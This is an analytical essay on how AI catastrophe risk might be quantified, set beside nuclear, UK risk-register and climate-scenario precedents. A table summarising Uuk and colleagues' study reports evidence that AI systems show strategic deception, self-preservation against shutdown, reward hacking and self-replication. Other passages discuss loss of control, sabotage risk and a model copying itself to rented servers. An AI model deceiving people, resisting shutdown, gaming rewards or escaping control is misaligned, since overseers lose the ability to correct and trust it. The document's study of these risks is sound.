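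Tegmark calls the probability the "Compton constant", a term he and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced that spring in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025). The paper points out that other dangerous technologies have numerical limits. The United States requires fewer than one aircraft fatality per 100,000 hours and less than one case of reactor core damage per 10,000 years of operation. The paper proposes estimating the AI figure from tests in which weaker AI systems try to supervise stronger ones. The tests so far have used only simplified games, and the paper says more realistic ones would be needed before the results could be used to estimate the real risk.

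The name refers to a story about the first atomic bomb. In 1942 Edward Teller asked whether a nuclear explosion could set off a runaway reaction in the air's nitrogen. Robert Oppenheimer raised the concern with Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory. In the popular version, Compton had the odds calculated, found them tiny and let the test go ahead.

This version comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had talked to Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage. Compton told her he would have stopped if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and she wrote that the calculation came out slightly lower. Later accounts have garbled the figure. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* and the Guardian both give it as one in three million.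 Engels and colleagues, who call the story apocryphal, give it as three in 100,000, about ninety times as high as Horgan's figure.

Hans Bethe, who did the early calculations and led the project's theoretical division, denied that there had been any such probability. He told Horgan in 1991 that he had quickly found the reaction incredibly unlikely, and that more detailed work by Emil Konopinski and others had then shown it to be impossible. Bethe thought Compton had never seen these results. When a professor repeated Buck's figure in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", as Inside Science reports. A 1946 report by three of the project's scientists supports him. They found that the reaction would always lose more energy as radiation than it released, and they calculated a safety margin but gave no odds.

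Bethe's reply does not fully settle the question, however. The laws of physics determined whether the air would burn, but in July 1945 someone could still reasonably have asked how likely it was that the physicists had made a mistake. The answer would have been a subjective probability greater than zero. The 1946 report called for further work because its argument was complex and it lacked good experimental data.

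The history is a weaker precedent for Tegmark's proposal than the name suggests. The physicists could use well-tested laws to show that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere at any temperature it might reach. AI developers have no comparable theory of when an AI system escapes control, so their figure would depend far more on judgment. Still, a company that had to publish a figure would also have to publish its reasoning, which outsiders could then check for mistakes.

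### What probabilities make possible

Probabilities are useful largely because they allow comparison. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. If the driver had said only that a crash was plausible, the passenger would have learned little, since a crash is plausible on any taxi ride. A ministry likewise needs some idea of the size of each risk to rank loss of control of AI against a flood. The figures must cover similar outcomes over similar periods, so aircraft deaths per hour cannot be compared directly with a chance of catastrophe by 2070.

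Comparing risks doesn't always require precise probabilities. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) uses an economic model to estimate how much a planner acting for all of humanity would pay to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, and concludes that even a low probability justifies substantial spending on safety research. If that is right, a government that accepts that the risk isn't negligible can increase its spending before experts agree on whether the risk is 2% or 20%. Scenarios without probabilities could show how severe each outcome would be, how much warning there would be and which precautions would help, but not whether the next million should go to AI safety or to flood defences.

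Another advantage is that probabilities can be combined, across different routes to a catastrophe or over time. Engels and colleagues consider a case in which people must supervise a new superintelligent system at regular intervals, and any failure means permanent loss of control. If the chance of failure is *p* each time, the chance of still being in control after *n* rounds is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With one round a year and a 1% chance of failure in each, the probability of having kept control falls to one half after 69 years. At 0.1%, this takes almost 700 years. A risk that looks tolerable for a single product launch may be intolerable when it is repeated every year. A scenario without probabilities can show that the danger recurs and that two routes to disaster share a weak point, such as poor monitoring, but it can't show whether control is likely to last for decades or centuries.

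Forecasters who give numbers can also be scored later. Suppose one agency gives an 80% chance that AI agents will complete month-long software projects by the end of 2027, and another gives 30%. If it happens, the squared error is 0.04 for the first agency and 0.49 for the second. One result proves little, but after fifty such questions the average errors show which agency's numbers deserve more trust. Organisers of forecasting tournaments already keep such scores. The method works badly for the estimates that matter most. Nobody can score Carlsmith's 5% before 2070 unless the catastrophe happens first, and the catastrophe might leave nobody able to score it.

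Readers can also check unweighted scenarios against events. A report can list early signs that the world is moving towards one of its scenarios, and a set of scenarios has clearly failed if events fall outside its range. But a broad set is unlikely to fail this way. If a report describes stalled, slow, steady and accelerating progress as plausible, almost any outcome will match one of its scenarios, and readers cannot tell whether the match reflects foresight.

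Finally, numbers make it easier to find out where people disagree. Two experts may both call an AI takeover plausible when one means 1% and the other 30%, and they can work together for years without noticing. Once each has filled in Carlsmith's table, they may find that they disagree only about how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power, and can look for experiments that bear on that. Numbers also help readers who find a step in a scenario rather unlikely, as most people do with most steps, to work out how much their doubt should change the conclusion. A scenario without numbers can't help them do this, even if it sets out its steps clearly enough for readers to reject any they think impossible.

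## Positions in between: graded plausibility, likelihood bands and risk thresholds

Many people who have to act on AI risk want more than a bare scenario but distrust a single percentage. Researchers, civil servants and AI companies have developed several formats in between. Some give likelihood in coarse steps, while others rate something else, such as the quality of the evidence, in words that sound like likelihood.

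### Grading the evidence

Uuk and colleagues graded loss of control "weakly plausible" based on a review of experiments. They identified eight properties that would make an AI system harder to control, drawing on published accounts of how people might lose control of AI. They then chose 19 studies that tested AI systems for these properties. Some studies covered several properties, so they had 25 results to rate.

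Three of the researchers rated each result independently and settled disagreements by majority vote. They asked whether the test measured the property it was meant to measure, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. On each question, a result could get "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". Fixed rules then turned the three marks into a grade:

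- A result with any "insufficient" mark is "speculative".
- A result with at least two "reasonable" marks is "highly plausible" if it supports the property and "highly implausible" if it counts against it.
- Any other result is "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible".

A property gets the best grade among its results if they mostly point the same way. If they conflict and neither side is stronger, the property is "speculative".

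| Property of the AI system | Results for | Results against | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception: misleads people to achieve something | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness: knows what it is and what situation it is in | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible |
| Agency: plans and acts on its own | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion: changes people's minds | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
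| Reward hacking: exploits flaws in how training rewards it | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation: resists being shut down | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication: makes and maintains copies of itself | 1 | 1 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation: learns a goal that fits training but not later use | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible |

The overall verdict for loss of control is "weakly plausible" because no property got a stronger grade in favour. The verdict isn't calculated from these eight grades, since nobody has a validated model of how the properties combine.

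Uuk and colleagues chose to grade evidence because most of the studies do not discuss probabilities, and exact figures would be hard to justify. Their grade reflects the strength of the evidence rather than the probability of the risk, and a rare behaviour can have stronger evidence than a common one. For example, twenty realistic, well-designed tests might show that an AI system deceives its users once in a million conversations, while the only evidence for a behaviour that happens every day might be two crude tests.

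Experiments on other verbal terms suggest that readers can still easily take a low grade to mean "unlikely", and some of the advice to regulators makes this mistake easier. Uuk and colleagues tell regulators with limited resources not to divert them from risks with stronger evidence, so the grade would set priorities much as a probability would. They also warn that loss of control may look less well supported than simpler risks even when the danger is comparable. Their advice is sound for spending on research but much less so for spending on protection.

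The grade may also lag behind a growing danger. None of the 25 results got "reasonable" for holding outside the laboratory. Results on the most dangerous properties may be unable to get that mark, because researchers cannot responsibly let an AI system try to escape in the real world. A result can still earn a top grade on the other two questions, but only one did, and it was evidence against situational awareness. The studies also tested systems released up to mid-2025, which are now well behind the best. A label such as "limited evidence, mostly in favour" would give the same information with less risk of confusion.

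### Likelihood bands in the UK's risk register

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of its internal assessment of the most serious risks to the country. Emergency planners, businesses and voluntary organisations use it to decide what to prepare for. It does rate likelihood, but in five bands:

| Score | Chance of the scenario within the period |
|---|---|
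| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

Each boundary on the 1-to-5 likelihood scale is about five times the one below it, so an official who isn't sure whether a risk is 7% or 20% can still give it a score. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the period for assessing likelihood is two years for malicious risks such as cyber attacks, which can change quickly, and five years for the rest. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, from an earlier edition, says that the department responsible for a non-malicious risk first estimates a percentage from data, modelling and expert analysis, then converts it into a score. A second 1-to-5 scale rates the impact.

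The likelihood applies to a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, the worst plausible version of a risk once officials have excluded highly unlikely extremes. Without this rule, according to official guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), departments could choose any version they liked, and the government might compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another. For a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, the scenario assumes that up to half the population falls ill. It scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood. The guide labels a likelihood of 4 "High", although the chance may be as low as 5%.

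The scores depend heavily on where officials draw the line between a reasonable worst case and an extreme. Suppose a flood that damages 10,000 homes has a 10% chance and one that damages 100,000 homes has a 0.8% chance. The first scores 4 for likelihood and the second scores 2, but neither is a score for flooding as a whole. Officials also have to judge what is too unlikely to include before they can estimate how likely the rest is, as the ScenarioMIP team did when it excluded SSP5-8.5. This choice could be decisive for AI, since human extinction might well be excluded.

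The two periods also make scores harder to compare. A malicious risk with a 3% chance over two years scores 3, but at the same rate its chance over five years would be about 7%, which would score 4.

A risk register can also list the right type of risk but describe the wrong scenario. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* reports that an influenza pandemic topped the UK's register from 2008 to 2020. The resulting preparations did not allow for infected people without symptoms spreading the disease, as happened with COVID-19.

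### How AI falls outside the bands

The UK government scores only *acute* risks in this way, meaning distinct events that call for an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. It classes AI, like climate change and antimicrobial resistance, as a *chronic* risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. Its 2025 *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers 26 such risks. According to the analysis, these risks are systemic and enduring, which makes "traditional, probabilistic impact assessments less effective", so it uses workshops and scenarios instead. The AI entry discusses biased decisions, disinformation, job losses, crime and the possible use of AI to design bioweapons, but it gives no likelihood score and doesn't mention loss of control.

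AI does affect the bands indirectly. Departments must show how chronic risks make acute ones worse, and the guide notes that AI can automate cyber attacks and make them faster. So the score for cyber attacks already includes some of the danger from AI, but a reader can't tell how much.

Classing all of AI as a chronic risk makes sense for job losses but less sense for an AI model that copies itself to rented servers. That would call for an emergency response within hours, so it fits the government's definition of an acute risk. *Capability-Based Planning* argues that the system excludes by definition the kind of unforeseen event that advanced AI could cause. It adds that the internal assessment leaves out risks with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year.

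That minimum should not exclude loss of control from the register. If Carlsmith's figure of 10% by 2070 is spread evenly over the 48 years from 2022, the risk is about 0.2% a year, roughly 200 times the minimum. Over five years it is about 1.1%, just inside the 1–5% band. An even spread is unrealistic, since the danger depends on how capable AI systems are, but the calculation shows that the scale can include a risk of this size.

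A lack of precedents doesn't rule out a score either. The register already includes a score for a nuclear miscalculation between other countries, which has no past cases to count. Experts have also rated AI risks on a similar grid. For MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of 24 AI risks between 2025 and 2030. They assumed that companies and governments would carry on as before. An expert could give 60 points to minor harm and 3 to catastrophic harm instead of choosing a single worst case, which avoids the problem with the two floods.

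A better argument for separate treatment is that five years is too short to assess risks that build up slowly. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, responded to the 2023 register by asking for chronic risks, including extreme ones, to be assessed over 15 to 25 years. The government could still use likelihood bands over a longer period, for example by publishing one for loss of control over 20 years next to its account of the gradual effects of AI.

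### Writing the catastrophe first and pricing it afterwards

*Dark Speculation* addresses a different weakness of risk registers: officials can only score dangers they have thought of. It takes as its model an exercise in which the US government sends insurers a description of an invented terrorist attack and asks what it would cost them. In one scenario, a car bomb explodes at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday at a named street corner in Atlanta and spreads radioactive caesium about ten kilometres downwind. The insurers estimate the property damage, lost business and claims from injured workers.

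For AI, the paper proposes that an agency, such as a public body, an insurer or a non-profit, write a detailed story of a catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, the specialists who price insurance, then estimates the probability of the event over a given period and the losses if it happens. The agency combines these estimates with earlier ones, publishes the story and the updated total, and starts another. The underwriters also revise their figures as real incidents occur.

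One of the paper's own stories has a terrorist use an AI system to find a nerve agent that is easy to make and release it on the New York subway. Suppose the underwriters put the chance of this at 1 in 2,000 a year and the losses at $4 billion. The story then adds $2 million to the expected annual loss. Over all the stories, the total is

expected annual loss = λ₁ξ₁ + λ₂ξ₂ + …

where λ is the expected number of such events a year and ξ is the average loss from each. The paper compares this with the estimate of an analyst who doesn't take part in the exercise and has only a probability π of thinking of a given danger. On average, this analyst's estimate is too low by (1 − π)λξ for each danger. If there is a 25% chance that the analyst would have considered the subway attack anyway, the average shortfall is $1.5 million.

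This result depends on the underwriters being right on average. The paper allows for errors in their loss estimates but assumes they cancel out. It acknowledges that there is no "reality check" until a catastrophe happens. If the underwriters overestimated the subway risk tenfold, they would add $20 million for a danger worth $2 million, and an analyst who had never thought of the risk would be closer to the truth.

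The paper separates the writers from the underwriters to guard against such inflated estimates, and warns that an alarming story could lead a regulator to ban or delay AI without good reason. Writers who have spent weeks making a catastrophe coherent may not be the best judges of how likely it is, whereas underwriters can read the finished story sceptically and give it a probability close to zero. The separation should also help the writers, since they can include a strange idea without having to defend its odds first. But separating the roles may not be enough, because the underwriters still have to read the story, and a vivid one could influence them too.

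The terrorism exercise is also only a partial precedent. Insurers mainly report losses in it, so it does not show that underwriters can estimate the probability of an unprecedented attack, which is harder.

Details such as a street corner and a wind direction help an insurer estimate losses, but a useful probability has to cover a class of similar events, and the paper leaves open how much detail underwriters need to assign one. If two stories stand for overlapping classes, such as attacks on the subway and attacks with nerve agents, the total will count some attacks twice. The model also requires the average loss to be finite, which is reasonable for a car bomb but contentious for human extinction.

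The exercise could help prevent catastrophes even if its estimates are poor. Under the paper's method, writers include a step at which someone could have stopped the catastrophe. In the subway story, an AI company could detect the request for a nerve agent and alert the security services, who could then check laboratories for the ingredients. A government could set up such an alert without trusting the figure of 1 in 2,000. But according to the paper, a long list of stories can also make people overconfident, because they may underestimate the dangers that nobody has yet imagined.

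### Thresholds for AI companies

AI companies have to decide whether a model is safe enough to develop or release. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compared two kinds of limit for such decisions in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). A *risk threshold* is a limit on risk, for example that a model must not raise the annual chance of a mass-casualty attack by more than one percentage point. A *capability threshold* is a limit on what a model may be able to do without stronger safeguards, such as guiding a novice through producing a known pathogen.

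They found risk thresholds more principled, because risk is what people care about, but harder to apply, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. They therefore recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. A company would estimate probabilities when it set its capability thresholds, and afterwards would mostly need to test what its models can do.

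Suppose, for example, that five groups a year attempt an attack, and each has a 0.2% chance of success without AI. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 1% a year. If the company allows a rise of one percentage point, it can accept a model that raises each group's chance to 0.4%, because the annual chance is then about 2%. But if twenty groups attempt an attack, the same model raises the annual chance from about 4% to about 8%. The model would still pass the capability test, but the increase would be nearly four times the company's limit. Companies would therefore have to repeat the estimate whenever the number of attackers, the safeguards or the ways people use the model changed.

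Capability thresholds let companies agree in advance what to do when a model crosses one, without predicting when that will happen. But *Capability-Based Planning* points out that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one.

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign it must assess four risks: loss of control, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They agree to write scenarios for each risk, test their models and estimate the probability and severity of the harm.

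The Code requires companies to judge how probable a risk is, but they don't have to use percentages. A company may give a range of probabilities and losses, rate probability as "unlikely" and impact as "high", or give a single score such as "moderate". A grade like "weakly plausible" would not be enough on its own, because it rates only the evidence. The company then compares the risk with tiers it has set in advance. It must define these tiers by what the model can do and may add risk estimates, so it can base the final decision mainly on capabilities.

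### What "very low" means in developers' reports

Anthropic, one of the companies that signed the Code, describes the risks from its models largely in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), on the more powerful Claude Mythos Preview, put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models".

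In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low". In the system card published with its Claude Fable 5.1 model, the company attributed the change to "increased uncertainty" after reports of how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Readers can't tell from the two words alone how large the change was. It could have been from 0.1% to 1%, or from 2% to 4%.

The explanation also confuses the size of a risk with confidence in the estimate, though the two are legitimately connected. Suppose staff were sure that the risk was 0.1%, and the incidents then persuaded them that there was a 20% chance it was really 5%. Their overall estimate would rise to about 1.1%, although they would still consider 0.1% the most likely value. Those figures would show a reader that the rise came entirely from doubt about the earlier analysis, which the change from "very low" to "low" doesn't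 show. The reader could then ask what evidence would remove the doubt.

The words are also easy to mix up. On 25 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for two other models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The summary had described the alignment risk as "low", while a later section called it "very low". Few outside readers could have noticed the problem from the summary alone.

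Words become even harder to interpret when a company combines them. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's account of Anthropic's August report, describes how the company divides the risk from misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend) into several types and treats each as the product of three factors. For misalignment that staff already know about, the probability that it exists is "high", because they have seen examples, while the expected harm and the chance that safeguards fail are both "low". This resembles Carlsmith's table with words in place of numbers. If "high" means 90% and "low" means 10%, the product is 0.9%. If "low" means 1%, the product is 0.009%, a hundred times smaller.

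Outsiders can still challenge the reasoning behind a verbal rating, even without a percentage. Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, rated the catastrophic risk from AI that automates research and development as "very low". After seeing some non-public material, METR concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report did not adequately support this rating. But nobody can check later whether "very low" was accurate, since hardly any outcome would contradict it.

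It is also unclear what a change of rating should lead to. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low", and both "very low" and "low" seem to meet that standard. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company did not plan to release its strongest internal model at the time of the August report but was not slowing development broadly. If the policy had set a limit of, say, 1% a year, readers could ask whether the new rating was above or below it. British planners call anything from 5% to 25% "High", so a company could describe a risk as "low" that a ministry would rate "High".

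### Whether a compromise keeps the faults of both sides

People who reject probabilities can object that these formats still depend on judgments nobody can justify. To put loss of control in the 1–5% band, an official has to decide that its chance is below 5%, and experts disagree about that. Readers may also trust a band in a government register more than the guess behind it deserves. *Capability-Based Planning* would replace the ranking for AI with a test of whether the government could cope with each of a wide range of scenarios. Officials can work out who would detect a model that had copied itself to rented servers, and who could order the servers shut down, without knowing how likely this is.

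People who want numbers object that a compromise gives up most of what makes probabilities useful. Nobody can multiply "low" by "somewhat low" or score either against what happens, and a band of 1–5% covers a fivefold range. They would say the reader still gets a disputed judgment, but without the precision that might have justified making it.

Bands with published limits hold up fairly well against both objections. Two experts who put a risk at 6% and 20% can agree on the 5–25% band, and often that is all a decision requires. For example, if a shutdown system is worth buying when the chance of loss of control is above 2%, a risk in that band justifies it. If the risk were in the 1–5% band, the ministry would need a finer estimate for that one purchase, because the 2% threshold falls inside the band. Bands can also be partly checked against what happens. If a register has twenty separate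 risks in the 1–5% band, between 0.2 and 1 of them should occur in the period on average. If five occurred, the scores were probably too low.

Words without numerical limits do much worse. Choosing "low" already requires a judgment about likelihood, so it doesn't avoid the problem that opponents of probabilities raise, and readers can't combine the word with other estimates or check it. A company could fix much of this by adding a range and a time period next to the word, with a separate grade for the evidence, such as "low: 1–5% over five years, weak evidence".

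## What readers did with unweighted climate scenarios, 2001 to 2026

Schneider expected readers given emission scenarios without probabilities to supply their own probabilities. Climate researchers, banks and governments have since used several generations of such scenarios, leaving a long record of what they did with them.

### Equal weights in 2001

In its 2001 assessment, the IPCC projected that without climate policy the world would warm by 1.4°C to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100. It didn't say whether 5.8°C was nearly as likely as 3°C or far less likely. That July, Wigley and Raper tried to assign probabilities to the range in *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*.

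They picked five uncertain quantities: emissions, climate sensitivity, the carbon cycle, the effect of aerosols (small airborne particles that mostly cool the planet) and the rate at which the ocean mixes heat downwards. For all of these except emissions, they could build a probability distribution from scientific estimates. For climate sensitivity, for example, they assumed a 90% chance of a value between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. For emissions they had only the IPCC's scenarios and its statement that none was the most likely, so they gave 35 scenarios the same weight. They then divided the distribution for sensitivity into 25 equally likely slices and each of the other three into five, and ran a simple climate model for every combination:

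35 × 25 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 109,375 runs

In 90% of the runs, the world warmed by 1.7°C to 4.9°C. The median was about 3.1°C, and only 0.6% of the runs exceeded the IPCC's upper limit of 5.8°C.

The finding that 5.8°C was very unlikely doesn't depend much on the equal weights. The IPCC had reached that figure by combining the highest emissions with a climate sensitivity of 4.2°C. Wigley and Raper's distribution gives about an 8% chance of a higher sensitivity. Even a reader who was certain of the highest emissions would therefore put the chance of exceeding 5.8°C at roughly 8%, if the other quantities stayed near their middle values.

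The median depends more on the weights. Several modelling groups had produced versions of the same storyline, so storylines with more versions got more weight. Wigley and Raper wrote that the assumption of equal likelihood needed further study and gave a reason to doubt it. Some high-emission scenarios implied so much ozone pollution that governments would probably respond, which could reduce the heating by up to 1 watt per square metre.

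In *Probabilistic Projections of Baseline 21st Century CO2 Emissions* (2019), Srikrishnan, Guan and colleagues call it "problematic" to treat all scenarios as equally likely. But Wigley and Raper had no neutral alternative, because any other weights would have expressed their own opinions about a century of population growth, technology and politics. The people who wrote the scenarios knew more about these subjects than Wigley and Raper did.

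Some environmental groups strongly criticised the lack of likelihoods in the IPCC's scenarios, according to a later review by Dutch researchers that Pielke and Ritchie (2021) quote in *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality*. In some of the scenarios, emissions fell modestly without any climate policy, and the groups feared readers would conclude that the problem might partly solve itself.

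### How a high scenario became "business as usual"

According to Pielke and Ritchie, the IPCC emphasised four scenarios in 2000 so that users would not treat a middle one as the most likely future. Many users then treated the highest scenario in the next set as the most likely.

Climate modellers needed new scenarios by 2010 to be ready for the IPCC's 2013 report. Other researchers could not write new storylines about society by then, so the designers of the Representative Concentration Pathways chose four levels of heating first and left the storylines for later. They took each pathway from a different integrated assessment model, with its own assumptions about population, wealth and technology. RCP8.5 was the only one of the four without climate policy.

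The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather explains in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* (2019) that when its creators published the details in 2011, RCP8.5 was at about the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios in the literature, meaning that about nine in ten had less heating. Readers could have learned from this ranking that RCP8.5 was near the top of the range, though it doesn't imply a 10% chance of at least that much heating.

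The designers said they attached no likelihood to any of the pathways. They had also warned users in 2010 not to treat RCP8.5 as the no-policy reference for the other three, because it rested on different assumptions about society.

The label "business as usual" came from the paper that introduced RCP8.5. Its lead author, Keywan Riahi, described the pathway as "a high-emission business as usual scenario". He meant it was at the high end of possible futures without climate policy, but other researchers repeated the label and dropped the qualification. Riahi later told Hausfather he wished he had been clearer.

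Researchers also used RCP8.5 as a baseline because they needed a future without climate policy to estimate what policy would achieve, and it was the only such pathway available. Pielke and Ritchie add that the IPCC itself labelled it the only business-as-usual scenario in the set. It also looked realistic at the time, since global carbon dioxide emissions had risen by 30% in a decade and coal use by nearly 50%.

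*How Climate Science Lost Its Way on Scenarios* (Pielke 2026) summarises counts of how often authors mentioned each of four pathways. If they had mentioned all four equally often, RCP8.5's share would have been 25%. The table also includes two counts of papers, the first from Pielke's article with Ritchie.

| What the researchers counted | Result for RCP8.5 |
|---|---|
| Share of mentions in the IPCC's fifth assessment | About a third |
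| Share of mentions in the US National Climate Assessment of 2018 | More than half |
| Share of mentions in the IPCC's special report on the ocean and ice | Nearly 60% |
| Papers using it, January 2020 to mid-June 2021 | Almost 7,200 |
| Papers using it, January 2025 to mid-May 2026 | About 7,500 |

These figures show how often researchers used RCP8.5, but not how often they called it business as usual. Hausfather wrote in 2019 that "hundreds" of papers had used the label. In an email quoted in Reason's *Worst-Case 'Climate Porn' Is Counterproductive to Addressing Real Climate Change*, he said "thousands". Neither estimate comes with a count, so the number of mislabelled papers is uncertain by perhaps a factor of ten, although nobody in the dispute denies that the mislabelling was common.

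Pielke reports that the 2018 US assessment treated RCP8.5 as the world without climate policy and RCP4.5 as the world in which policy succeeds. These labels can exaggerate the benefit of policy. If a study projected 100,000 heat deaths a year under RCP8.5 and 40,000 under RCP4.5, for example, policy would appear to save 60,000 lives a year. But if a more typical no-policy future would have 70,000 deaths, policy would save only 30,000. RCP8.5 also assumes unusually high population growth, so part of the difference between the two projections could come from its larger population.

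### The coal assumption

In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued that RCP8.5 rested on a mistake about coal. Published accounts of the increase in coal it assumes by 2100 range from fivefold to about eightfold, depending on the measure. Pielke explains in *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy* that the model behind RCP8.5 assumed all this coal would be available and set no limit based on how much companies could recover. In the model, coal kept getting cheaper while solar, wind and nuclear power stopped improving, so coal displaced its rivals. Factories increasingly turned it into liquid fuel to replace oil.

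In reality, global coal use has been roughly flat since 2013, and solar power has become much cheaper. Pielke points out that solar costs had already been falling for decades, so the modellers had evidence against their assumption when they made it.

A probability calculated from the same models would have contained the same mistake. In 2009, for example, Andrei Sokolov and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a probabilistic forecast of the century's climate without new policy. Hausfather cites it in *An assessment of current policy scenarios over the 21st century* as evidence that many researchers then expected 4°C or 5°C of warming by 2100. He now puts the central estimate under current policies below 3°C. Policies adopted since 2009 explain some of the difference, but the forecast shows that researchers who used probabilities could also expect very high emissions.

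Outside experts might not have caught the error in 2011 either. In 2008, Pielke, Wigley and a colleague had criticised the IPCC's scenarios for assuming that economies would cut their emissions per dollar of output too easily without policy. If asked how likely RCP8.5 was, such experts might have given it a substantial probability.

By 2019 researchers had published some probabilities for RCP8.5, but the estimates differed widely. Hausfather's explainer from that year cites a survey in which energy experts gave RCP8.5 a 5% chance among futures without climate policy. It also cites a study, co-written by the economist William Nordhaus, that gave a 35% chance of exceeding RCP8.5 by the end of the century. The two figures measure slightly different things, but either would have been enough to show that RCP8.5 was not the expected future.

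### The exchange in *Nature*

In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, Hausfather and Peters (January 2020) urged researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. They argued that more realistic baselines would lead to better policy, and that the world described in RCP8.5 was becoming less plausible every year. They also recommended assigning probabilities to the emission scenarios.

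Lawrence, Haasnoot and Lempert rejected this proposal for fear of a "false sense of certainty". In their reply, *Climate change: making decisions in the face of deep uncertainty*, they argued that planners who look instead for actions that work across many scenarios learn which uncertainties matter most to their choices, and are less likely to delay or to commit themselves too early.

The two pairs of recommendations suit different readers. A city can often build part of a defence and wait, as Lawrence and her colleagues suggest. A researcher estimating how much damage climate policy would prevent has to compare a future with the policy to one without it. The researcher could use several futures without the policy, but would still have to tell readers whether the worst of them is typical.

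Addressing Hausfather and Peters's main complaint didn't require exact probabilities. The words "unlikely worst case" would have corrected the "business as usual" label without telling a city whether the chance was 5% or 10%. The IPCC later did roughly this. In 2021 it called the likelihood of the highest scenarios low, and in 2022 it wrote that they had become considerably less likely but could not be ruled out. It also stated that RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 were not typical business-as-usual projections.

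Researchers continued to use RCP8.5 at about the same rate, if Pielke's count for 2025 and 2026 is comparable with the earlier one. Many of them may have kept the scenario but dropped the label, so their continued use of it doesn't show that the IPCC's wording failed. To find out, someone would have to compare how a sample of papers from before and after 2022 describe the scenario.

### What extreme scenarios are for

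Climate modellers have good reason to run a scenario they don't expect to happen. Temperature and rainfall vary naturally, so a small change due to greenhouse gases is hard to detect. If a region's rainfall varies by 10% from one decade to the next, it is hard to tell whether greenhouse gases caused a 5% change, but a scenario that changes rainfall by 30% gives a clear result. Modellers can then estimate how strongly rainfall responds to warming and apply the estimate to milder scenarios.

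Gavin Schmidt, who directs NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, gives other examples in *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026). In its sixth assessment, the IPCC described the world at 2°C, 3°C and 4°C of warming by averaging the models that reached each temperature. Enough models reached 3°C and 4°C only under SSP5-8.5. Without that scenario, governments would have known less about the worlds they most wanted to avoid. These temperatures could also result from lower emissions if the climate turned out more sensitive than expected or warming soils and oceans absorbed less carbon.

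Schmidt also defends the use of RCP8.5 in studies of ice sheets. In one large comparison, no model simulated Greenland's ice melting as fast as it actually was, even under RCP8.5. He suggests that when a model responds too weakly to heating, using more heating than anyone expects may produce a more realistic result. This argument is weaker than the others because nobody could know in advance how much extra heating would be right, so the two errors would cancel out only by luck.

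Schmidt calls it "dumb and lazy" to count mentions of RCP8.5 as evidence of misconduct. He is right that a count can't distinguish a study of ice physics from a misleading forecast of damages. Pielke replied in a comment under the post that he had long accepted legitimate scientific uses for extreme scenarios. He objects to using them to inform decisions, and would separate exploratory research from research for planners. Schmidt concedes that consultants and banks have treated climate projections as predictions, and that people planning for climate change have often assumed one pathway was the most likely.

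Giving each scenario a likelihood would not have interfered with any of the scientific uses. Researchers who want a strong signal can get it from a scenario with a 5% or even a 0% chance. The likelihood would have mattered to the banks and planners, who needed to know whether a scenario was a forecast or a severe test.

### The retirement of the highest scenario

US politicians also took up the criticism of RCP8.5. *Factcheck* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026), an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, traces this to *Project 2025*, the Heritage Foundation's 2023 plan for a second Trump presidency. The plan called for the Environmental Protection Agency to stop using "unrealistic climate scenarios", including those based on RCP8.5.

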